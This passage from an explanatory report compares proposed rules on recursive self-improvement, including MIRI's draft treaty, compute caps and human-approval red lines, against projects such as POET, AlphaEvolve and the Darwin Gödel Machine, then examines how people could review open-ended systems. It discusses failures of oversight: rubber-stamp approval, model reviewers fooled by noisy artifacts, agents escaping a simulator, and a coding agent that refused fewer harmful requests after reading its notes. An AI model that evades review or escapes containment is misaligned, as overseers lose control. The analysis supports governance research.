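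The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A university group could therefore run many small experiments without asking anyone, but it could not secretly train a large model in a reasonable time.

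The definition of a training run covers any process that optimises an AI's parameters, such as its weights. It includes "iterative self-play or curriculum training", so AdA's method counts. The definition applies whether a person or a program chooses the tasks.

The list of approved techniques would be a serious obstacle to an AI-generating algorithm above 10²² FLOP. One of Clune's three pillars is a search for new learning algorithms. If the search found one, nobody could use it in a training run above that threshold until the technical body added it to the list. Developers must also submit all their training data before the run begins, but a system that invents its tasks during training would not have all its data by then.

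#### The limits on research

Article VIII restricts some research regardless of how much computation it uses. It covers better methods for training general-purpose AI if they would significantly increase its capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" it needs. It also covers the design of more efficient AI chips, and ways of training AI across many scattered computers that would help people escape monitoring. A technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or prohibited.

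The treaty would allow and encourage research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. POET's walking robot would probably qualify, although Wang and colleagues built it to study open-ended learning rather than for practical use.

That research could lose its protection later. In their notes on Article VIII, Scher and colleagues list other approaches to AI that the treaty might restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, including "fast genetic algorithms," a form of evolutionary search. The head of the technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by the treaty's executive council, initially only the United States and China.

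### Rules about human approval

A red line in the 2024 Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety forbids an AI to copy or improve itself, or to create new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. It sets no limit on computing power, and it would allow even a very capable system to improve itself with that approval and assistance.

The wording does not specify whether people must approve a whole experiment, each change to the system or only the release of the final version. The meaning of "itself" is also unclear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement does not require one AI to rewrite its own code. It can happen in a research process that combines AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, so a description of the process has to specify how much people do and where. Fortune reports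 that companies also define recursive self-improvement differently. Some count any feedback from AI on improving a model, while others require AI to do the work fully autonomously.

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay on an online forum, proposes a much broader rule. In control engineering, a closed-loop system feeds its results back into its own behaviour. A machine that makes paperclips is closed-loop if it detects that output has fallen and adjusts its settings. An open-loop machine keeps the same settings, and someone else has to improve it.

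The essay suggests a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, and especially on "AIs that are used to either improve themselves or train other AIs". The reasoning is that a person who has to make each improvement also has a chance to decide whether it is a good idea.

It also lists several problems with the rule. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when someone connects them. A language model with fixed weights can look open-loop but still change its behaviour by remembering earlier results, as Voyager does with its library of skills. Open-loop AI can also become dangerous as people improve it. The essay offers the proposal as a partial measure that "perhaps makes us 20% safer", and gives no calculation for this guess.

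### The rules applied to five projects

The table below applies each proposal to four existing projects and to the plans of Recursive Superintelligence, the company Clune co-founded. For *A Narrow Path*, it uses the ban on AIs improving AIs, which decides most of the cases. The verdicts are interpretations, since no court or regulator has applied any of these texts.

| Proposal and deciding clause | POET in a toy simulator | AdA | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine | Recursive's stated plan |
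|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence: no superintelligence without consensus and public support | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden: superintelligence is the goal |
| *A Narrow Path*: no AIs improving AIs | Allowed: hand-written code trains the agents | Allowed: hand-written code trains the agent | Forbidden for improving AI, allowed for other problems | Forbidden: a language model rewrites an AI agent | Forbidden: the AI would improve itself |
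| *Keep the Future Human*: caps on computing power | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed: the search trains no model | Allowed: the search trains no model | Unclear: depends on the computing power it uses |
| MIRI's draft treaty: Articles I, IV and VIII | Allowed: below 10²² FLOP (Article IV) | Unclear: needs approval if above 10²² FLOP (Article IV) | Unclear: depends on how much it improves AI training (Article VIII) | Unclear: weights stay fixed, but research limits may apply (Article VIII) | Forbidden: seeks superintelligence (Article I) |
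| Beijing statement: no self-improvement without human approval and assistance | Allowed: the agents cannot change themselves | Allowed: the agent does not control its training | Allowed: engineers choose the problem and use the result | Unclear: people approved the experiment but not each change | Forbidden if it works without human intervention, as reported |
| Closed-loop moratorium: no AI that improves itself or trains other AIs without a human in the loop | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear: the model is fixed, but earlier results guide it | Forbidden | Forbidden |

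The caps in Aguirre's proposal would still apply to the language models that AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine use. They would restrict the companies that train those models, not the researchers who build a search around them.

AlphaEvolve is hard to classify because its status depends on the problem. When it looks for a faster way to multiply matrices, it resembles other mathematical software, except that faster matrix multiplication also helps to train neural networks. When it shortens Gemini's training, it is an AI helping to improve an AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as concrete forms of algorithmic self-improvement, and says that weak loops of this kind, still involving people, are arguably already running.

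MIRI's treaty sets a threshold of importance for such work. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by about 1%, which is not a dramatic improvement. A hundred successive improvements of that size would cut it by 63%, but each might be allowed if officials judged them separately. Using AlphaEvolve to design a more efficient AI chip would fall under the treaty's limits on research even if the gain were small.

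It is unclear whether the treaty would forbid the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its text and commentary suggest different answers. The text restricts methods for training AI and defines training as a change to parameters. Its list of methods for creating frontier models excludes prompting and other techniques that don't change a trained model's parameters. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the instructions and tools around a fixed model, so the text seems to permit it. But the commentary says the research ban must cover any advance that makes AI more capable, including better ways of running a model after training. The technical body would have to decide which reading to follow.

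Recursive's plan is the easiest to judge under most of the proposals, mainly because the company has described it so ambitiously. If the company described the same work more modestly, its status under the Statement on Superintelligence could change from "forbidden" to "unclear". The wording would matter less under the treaty, because officials could examine whether the work advanced towards superintelligence, whatever the company called it.

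### What compute caps miss and method bans catch

A small open-ended experiment such as POET can fall far below any cap. Even if each of the 256 processor cores in an original run performed 100 billion operations a second for ten days, the total would be about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.2% of the amount at which MIRI's treaty would begin to require approval. The Darwin Gödel Machine would not count as training at all, although its best agent scored more than twice as high on SWE-bench as its first.

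Leaving such experiments alone is mostly sensible, because a simulated robot that learns to step over stumps threatens no one and inspectors have limited time. But a small experiment might lead to a method that makes large amounts of computation unnecessary, which is the sudden jump Clune worried about in 2019. Inspectors would get no warning of that jump from a cap based on what today's methods can do with a given amount of computation.

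Method bans have the opposite fault. The proposed moratorium, read literally, would cover many control systems that engineers already keep safe by limiting how far and how fast the systems may change a setting. A control engineer replying to *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* pointed out that factories have used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s. In a chemical plant, for example, such a controller predicts how changing one setting will affect temperature or pressure, then makes adjustments as the measurements come in. Self-driving cars and some heating systems also work this way.

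The ban on AIs improving AIs would also cover harmless research. Generative Teaching Networks and PAIRED seem to break the rule in *A Narrow Path* because they use one neural network to help train another, though only to read digits or solve mazes. The original POET does not break it, because people wrote the code that mutates its obstacle courses. Enhanced POET is a borderline case, since an evolved neural network generates its landscapes. It would be odd for the legality of training a walking robot to depend on whether a neural network or a list of numbers described the ground, especially as neither version is more dangerous.

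A rule could avoid some of these results by combining tests. For instance, it could ban AIs from improving AIs only above a certain amount of computation or only for general-purpose systems. The treaty similarly limits its research restrictions to work that advances towards superintelligence. But officials then have to judge where the research is heading, which is difficult because, as Lehman and Stanley argued, people often fail to recognise stepping stones.

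### Why the proposers accept the cost

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on computing power would not last without such restrictions. According to the estimate they use, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. To keep up, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

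Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. An entirely different approach to AI might need much less. They therefore want to slow the search for better methods while the cap still works.

This is a good argument for restricting research into more efficient training. It applies less clearly to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose improvements may help a fixed model without reducing the compute needed to train the next one, and it hardly applies to POET. The argument also assumes that the historical rate of improvement would continue under the treaty. If the cap kept researchers from testing new methods at a large scale, progress might slow even without a research ban, although Scher and colleagues would not want to rely on that.

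They accept such losses because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement. They say people would give up useful AI capabilities, the American lead in the field, some secrecy and some freedom from surveillance. They also expect costs for industry and financial markets. These losses would be harder to justify if the chance of extinction were much smaller than 10%, or if the treaty did little to reduce it.

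Miotti makes a similar case in the Future of Life Institute interview. He compares limits on superintelligence to the rules that stop people from building nuclear weapons in their back gardens, which few people consider tyrannical. He acknowledges a trade-off between speed and safety, but expects AI to transform work and education even if nobody builds superintelligence for 20 years. The comparison is more persuasive for superintelligence itself than for the methods that might lead to it, because a bomb has few uses, while an AI that improves another AI may only be making a better translator.

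The benefit of all these rules depends on how self-improvement would go, which nobody can reliably predict. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. *From AGI to ASI* considers it possible that self-improvement will soon stall, perhaps because people cannot produce good enough tests and feedback quickly enough. In that case, a ban would prevent little harm and would still block useful research. IFP, a US think tank, finds evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but says that the effects of this automation on the pace of AI are less well understood. It recommends some preparation now and warns against slowing progress lightly, because more advanced AI could also bring large benefits.

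The proposers think this uncertainty favours acting early. If officials wait for clear proof of runaway improvement, the AI that provides it may already be able to do AI research by itself. To control such a system, governments would then have to monitor how people use finished models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive than monitoring training. The argument is reasonable for systems near that level of ability, but it gives much less reason to stop experiments that are far from reaching it.

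### What is binding in December 2026?

None of the six proposals is law as of December 2026. Two are signed statements, and the others are plans, a draft treaty and a forum essay.

In the United Kingdom, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill as a private member's bill. The text ControlAI drafted for it, described in *UK ASI Draft Bill*, would prohibit developing superintelligence in the country and restrict its "precursors". How it treated open-ended research would depend heavily on what counted as a precursor. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law because they get little time in Parliament.

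*US AI Policy Whiplash* (Nair, 2026) describes a bill to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. Announcing a bill does not change federal policy, though Nair presents it as a sudden change of direction by the federal government. Earlier that month, the G20 group of large economies had supported a set of non-binding AI principles that leave oversight to each industry's regulators.

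The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act does not ban a system from improving itself or choosing its own tasks. It also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, which would normally cover an experiment like POET. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the government has since withdrawn it.

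Companies have also made voluntary commitments. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that many AI developers have published safety policies describing the main risks they intend to reduce, including those from AI that does AI research autonomously. A company can usually rewrite its own policy, so the policy restricts open-ended research only while the company chooses to keep it.

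## Can people approve what an open-ended system learns?

The Beijing red line would let an AI system improve itself with human approval, but a person could give that approval at many different points. Suppose an environment generator invents household tasks for a simulated robot, much as OMNI-EPIC invents tasks for its agent. The system repeats a loop:

1. The generator proposes a task, such as stacking plates, and writes the code for it.
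2. A filter rejects tasks that don't run, that are too easy or too hard, or that repeat earlier ones.
3. The robot trains on a task that passed.
4. The program tests the robot.
5. It stores the task and the result in an archive, which the generator draws on for its next proposal.

### Where a person could step in

A person can approve the domain in a single decision before the run starts, by checking what the simulator contains and what the robot can do there. They then know the outer limits of the search but not which tasks the generator will invent. Their approval doesn't restrict the search within those limits. POET, AdA and Voyager all involved this decision, if only in the choice of the world where their agents would learn.

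A person who approves the generator knows a little more. They can read its instructions, let it run for an hour and look at what it proposes. But the proposals depend on the archive, so a generator that starts with tasks about plates and cupboards may propose quite different ones a month later. If every change to the generator also needs approval, the search can't freely improve its own way of inventing tasks, which is part of what Clune wanted from an AI-GA.

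A person who approves each task knows what the robot will practise and can reject dangerous tasks, such as those that involve throwing knives, but can't see what the robot will learn from the tasks they accept. They may also reject odd-looking tasks that would have been useful stepping stones.

A reviewer has to approve each update after training but before the new weights replace the old ones. Nobody can read a neural network's weights like code, so the reviewer has to judge the updated robot by testing it. This would slow the search greatly. Enhanced POET completed 60,000 rounds in about 12 days, or one every 17 seconds. A person who spent ten minutes on each round would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

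At release, the reviewer has a finished robot and can test it for as long as necessary. This hardly affects the search, which has already run. But the reviewer controls only where the robot goes, not what the system learned, so with approval only at release, the system would still direct its own learning.

### How much reviewing would it take?

Reviewing every task is feasible for a small system. Suppose the generator proposes 10,000 tasks a day, 1% pass the filter, and a person needs ten minutes to review each of those. The 100 tasks take about 17 hours, or roughly two reviewers working eight-hour days. The number of reviewers depends on both the generator and the filter, as these invented figures show:

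| Proposals a day | Share that pass the filter | Tasks to review | Hours of work | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 17 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100% (no filter) | 10,000 | 1,667 | 208 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 1,667 | 208 |

A large company could pay 208 reviewers, but a university laboratory could not. If a stricter filter passed only one in 10,000 of the million proposals, two reviewers would again be enough, and they would still see every task the robot trained on. But the filter would hamper the search, because software would reject 999,900 tasks a day and nobody would know which of them were stepping stones.

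Ecoffet and colleagues warn that a search that relies on human choices can be "intractably expensive". They suggest studying which kinds of human input make the most difference.

#### Samples and batches

Reviewers could check a random sample instead. Suppose 10,000 tasks pass the filter each day, ten of them are dangerous, and two reviewers check 100. They would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, they would have to check about 2,600 tasks, which would take 52 reviewers.

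If the generator makes the same mistake every day, the two reviewers have about an even chance of finding it within a week. They have a 99% chance of missing a dangerous task that appears only once. Sampling can therefore show how often a generator makes familiar kinds of mistakes, but it is a poor substitute for approval when the generator is meant to keep producing unfamiliar tasks.

Reviewers could also approve similar tasks together. "Put this ball in that box" may have a million colour combinations, and one decision could cover them all. If software sorted the day's 10,000 tasks into 100 families, two reviewers could check every family. They would then depend on the software to separate out any task that doesn't belong. It might group carrying a pan of boiling water to the table with carrying a cup, because the tasks look similar, even though the boiling water could scald somebody.

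#### When approval becomes a formality

People also get tired of judging results. In interactive evolution, a person picks the parents of each new generation. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) cites a normal limit of 10 to 20 generations for one user. The project's own website, where visitors could breed pictures, received almost 90,000 visits, but most visitors showed little interest in doing so.

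Picbreeder's users were volunteers judging pictures for fun, so the figures don't measure how carefully a paid safety reviewer would read the 48th task of the day. But the reviewer's job is harder in that they can't leave when they get bored, as Picbreeder's users could, and have to keep reading tasks that are nearly all harmless. Rejecting a task also takes more effort than accepting it, because the reviewer has to find a reason.

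Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. A filter that has passed a thousand good tasks could encourage this bias in reviewers. Developers could test for it by slipping known dangerous tasks into the queue and counting how many the reviewers miss. Without such a test, a record of 10,000 approvals doesn't show whether the reviewers examined the tasks carefully.

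### Approval before and after learning

However long an open-ended system has run, it will later produce less predictable artifacts, so nobody can give informed approval to every result in advance. A person can still approve an attempt without knowing what it will produce.

A reviewer of POET could have seen that the course with small stumps was harmless without predicting that a kneeling robot would learn to stand up on it. That surprise was welcome, but a household robot that practises opening a stuck drawer might just as unexpectedly learn to wrench furniture apart.

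People can judge an artifact better once it exists, because an open-ended system's results are by definition learnable. But the definition sets no limit on how long the learning takes, and a fast search may produce new results before reviewers understand the last one.

A developer could deal with this by holding each new artifact until somebody has inspected it. The program would train a copy of the robot but keep it out of the archive until it passed inspection. If the copy failed, the developer could delete it before anything else built on it. The search could work on other tasks while it waited, but long chains of discoveries would still be slow. If each inspection takes a day and every step builds on the one before, 100 stepping stones take at least 100 days, however many reviewers there are.

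Reviewing a trial afterwards doesn't help if the trial itself does the damage. Review can wait when a simulated robot breaks plates, because no real plates are broken. But if a laboratory makes the molecules that a program designs, someone has to check each design before the laboratory makes it. Approval has to come earliest where a single trial could do the most harm, even though the reviewer knows least at that point.

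### Can people steer an open-ended search?

Picbreeder is the best evidence that a search can be open-ended even when it needs constant human approval. A small neural network draws each picture by turning the position of every point into a colour. The user sees 15 pictures and picks the ones they like. The program then mutates the networks behind them, or combines several, to make the next 15. Users can publish a picture when they are satisfied with it, and anyone else can continue breeding from it. This branching solves much of the fatigue problem, because nobody has to take a picture all the way from random shapes to a finished design.

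Secretan and colleagues report that by 2011 users had published over 7,000 pictures from more than 140,000 generations. Each generation had 15 pictures, so people had looked over roughly two million. A generator that made a million proposals a day would produce that many in two days.

Most of the pictures these networks can draw are meaningless blobs, yet users found thousands of interesting ones. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) attributes Picbreeder's continuing novelty to its users having no single shared objective. Users' choices also favoured pictures that could still change. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) explains that a picture gains published descendants only if people like it and can still evolve something interesting from it.

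The person choosing could also be surprised by where the choices led. Stanley was breeding pictures from one that looked like an alien's face, selecting every parent himself, when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), this gave him the idea for novelty search.

Hughes and colleagues' formal definition does not allow the observer to intervene in the system, so Stanley could not have been Picbreeder's observer while he was selecting parents. We can instead count the users as part of the system and ask whether other people find the pictures new and learnable. Reviewers of an AI system would likewise count as part of it, and the system could remain open-ended if people outside it were still surprised by the artifacts the reviewers let through and learned from them. Hughes and colleagues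 mention Picbreeder's approach as one way to guide open-ended AI, though they regard steering such a system without ending its open-endedness as an unsolved problem.

Picbreeder was an easy case, since a person can judge a picture at a glance and a bad one hurts nobody. Its users chose what they wanted to see more of, whereas a safety reviewer mostly decides what to block. The archive also grew slowly. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reports almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users after seven years.

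#### A few choices among thousands

People can leave some selections to an automatic search. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2012) reused Lehman and Stanley's mazes with a program that let a user and the search take turns. The user saw 12 robots' paths through the maze and selected the promising ones. The user could then breed one new generation, run a short novelty search or have the program optimise towards the goal. After a novelty search, the program showed the user a new set of unusual robots to choose from.

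Six people who already knew about evolutionary algorithms each solved the hard maze five times. They needed about 7,500 trials on average, compared with 33,000 for novelty search alone. They made 32 choices per solution, about one for every 230 trials, and finished in under seven minutes.

The users had an advantage because they could see the whole maze. To find out how much that mattered, Woolley and Stanley ran an automatic search that rewarded robots for each point they passed on the correct route. The search still took about 27,000 trials. The users may have noticed things that the reward did not measure, such as a robot that looped back on itself before returning to the right path.

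This is encouraging for batch approval, because a person who checked only occasionally still had a large influence. But everyone in the experiment knew where the exit was, whereas a supervisor of an open-ended system may have no goal to judge progress by. The experiment also did not test safety.

#### Models that stand in for people

A model trained on human judgments could stretch the reviewers' time further. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, used such judgments to teach a program what people consider different. Their search fills an archive with good solutions of many kinds. Normally a researcher has to define the kinds, but here a person sees solution *a* and decides whether *b* or *c* is more like it. If the answer is *b*, the program adjusts its measure of distance, D, to reduce this penalty:

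max(0, m + D(a, b) − D(a, c))

The penalty disappears once *c* is farther from *a* than *b* is, by at least a margin m.

The timing of the judgments mattered. In a test with a robot arm, the search scored 54.5 out of 100 for quality and variety when the program learned only from judgments of early, random solutions. It scored 72.5 when the program kept collecting judgments as the search found better solutions, close to the 74.8 it scored with the correct measure of difference. The test used simulated human answers, so the results don't measure how well people judge. They suggest that a model of what reviewers approve would need regular updates, because judgments of early artifacts are a poor guide to later ones.

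For a test with generated images, Ding and colleagues used a model that had learned from real human judgments of similarity. In a blind study, people preferred the resulting images to those of a standard method by 58% to 32%. But similarity is easier to teach than danger, since most people can see whether two bears look alike.

A general-purpose model could also replace the reviewers entirely. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder and let vision-language models, which handle both images and text, do the choosing. Each run produced 2,000 published pictures. The researchers then measured how varied the pictures were in appearance and in what they seemed to depict, with higher numbers meaning more variety:

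| Who chose the pictures | Variety of appearance | Variety of subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| One model with standard settings | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model with 1,000 different personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Picbreeder's human users | 0.681 | 0.730 |

With standard settings, the model's pictures were more recognisable than random ones but hardly more varied. It kept returning to the same pictures and published dozens of near-copies. Instructions to adopt 1,000 different personalities raised the variety to about the human level, but 10–20% of the pictures in those archives were noisy patterns that people couldn't interpret, which a supervisor who looked only at the score would have missed. Earle and colleagues think these patterns fooled the models much as adversarial images do.

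Both failures matter for approval. A model that always gives high scores to the same kinds of artifacts would reject many stepping stones, and a search can find artifacts that a model accepts for no good reason. People would still have to check the model's decisions, though this would probably take fewer checks than reviewing every artifact themselves.

### Limits in place of constant approval

A developer could set limits beforehand and let the search run freely inside them. The simplest limit is a fixed, narrow domain, such as the game of Go. The search eventually runs out of new things to find in such a domain, though Hughes and colleagues note that people often make discoveries in narrow fields by experiment and reasoning.

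Restricting a system to one domain does little to limit it if the domain allows many kinds of action, as writing software does. Some domains would also need forbidden areas, and nobody knows how reliably a search can avoid those. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a small test in which novelty search has to find as many behaviours as it can without trying any that crash into a wall.

A limit on time or computing power gives people a fixed date to look at the results, and it need not reduce novelty much. AdA kept producing new abilities for about a month, so a one-week limit would have stopped it while it was still open-ended. The rule would also have to cover what happens after each run. If each new run starts from the previous run's archive, 50 one-week runs amount to one run of nearly a year with 50 chances to stop it, which help only if someone uses them. A time limit also doesn't protect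 against a danger that appears before the limit is reached.

A target task can determine when a run ends without guiding the search, and the difference is important. Picbreeder's users bred a picture of a skull in 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley recount that when researchers gave the same evolutionary algorithm that skull as a target, it failed in all 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each. The comparison is a little unfair, because the users had not set out to draw a skull and might have been just as pleased with something else. Even so, it suggests that constant comparison with a target can make a search fail.

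Novelty search avoids this problem by using the target only as a signal to stop, and an AI-GA could do the same. Its supervisors would still have to check everything else in the archive, because a search for something harmless may produce something harmful on the way.

The strongest of these arrangements is probably a sealed simulator. The system invents tasks and learns inside it without approval, and then the developer freezes one agent, reviews it and releases only that agent. The reviewer can repeat a test without the agent changing in between. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training agents in a rough simulation and testing them in a more accurate one, as an easy way to look for failures that might appear outside the simulator. For POET's walkers, this could be as simple as changing some physical constants.

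The arrangement leaves the search mostly unrestricted, and the developer can keep releasing new agents from it. But a frozen agent cannot adapt to its users, and review at release does not help if something gets out of the simulator before then. Such an escape is hardly a concern with a pair of simulated legs, but it is a serious one with an agent that writes code and looks for unusual ways to complete its tasks.

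### Learning outside the weights

Freezing an agent's weights does not necessarily stop it from learning. Voyager, for example, learns by adding skills to a library, without changing its model's weights. The frozen robot in the simulator would therefore need its memory frozen too.

In Earle and colleagues' version of Picbreeder, every session began with a fresh copy of the model, with no memory of earlier ones. The system still built on its past work because the pictures stayed in the archive and later copies could breed from them. A rule that covered only weight updates would not restrict this system, and neither would a rule that required erasing the model's memory after each session.

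A model's context, the text it has in front of it, can also change what a search produces. In that experiment, the variety of appearance was 0.614 when the model could see its previous step and 0.527 when it could not. Longer memories did not increase the variety further. Context can affect safety too, as it did for the coding agent that refused fewer harmful requests after reading its own notes.

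A rule could instead cover anything a system stores that affects its later behaviour, but that would include ordinary chat histories and shopping lists. A commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* suggests a narrower test, in which a chatbot that rereads its own words counts as a closed loop only if it also receives an evaluation of how well those words served some objective. This test would cover Voyager, which saves a program only after checking that it completed the task, and would exclude most chat histories. But it would not cover an agent that copied a bad habit from its notes without evaluating anything.

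The essay favors judging systems by degree. A model with no memory between conversations and a short context has little opportunity to respond to feedback, so it is safer than one that keeps everything. A regulator could apply this by requiring approval only for entries that last beyond one session and that the system can use without being asked.

A library entry should usually be easier to approve than a weight update, because people can read stored code and notes. A rule limited to weights would cover the learning that is hardest to inspect but exempt learning that reviewers could check more directly. It would also give developers a reason to move learning into libraries and archives, where nobody would have to review it.

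Removing a bad entry is hard because it can affect what the system learns later. Another commenter on the essay imagines a chatbot that checks new training material against facts it has already stored. If it stores a false fact, it will reject material that could correct the mistake. A faulty skill can also spread errors, because later programs may call it. To undo an approval, a supervisor has to find everything that came from it. This is possible for many Picbreeder pictures, because the surviving data include their complete ancestry. A skill library could keep the same kind of record, so that deleting one skill would also flag every later skill that depends on it.
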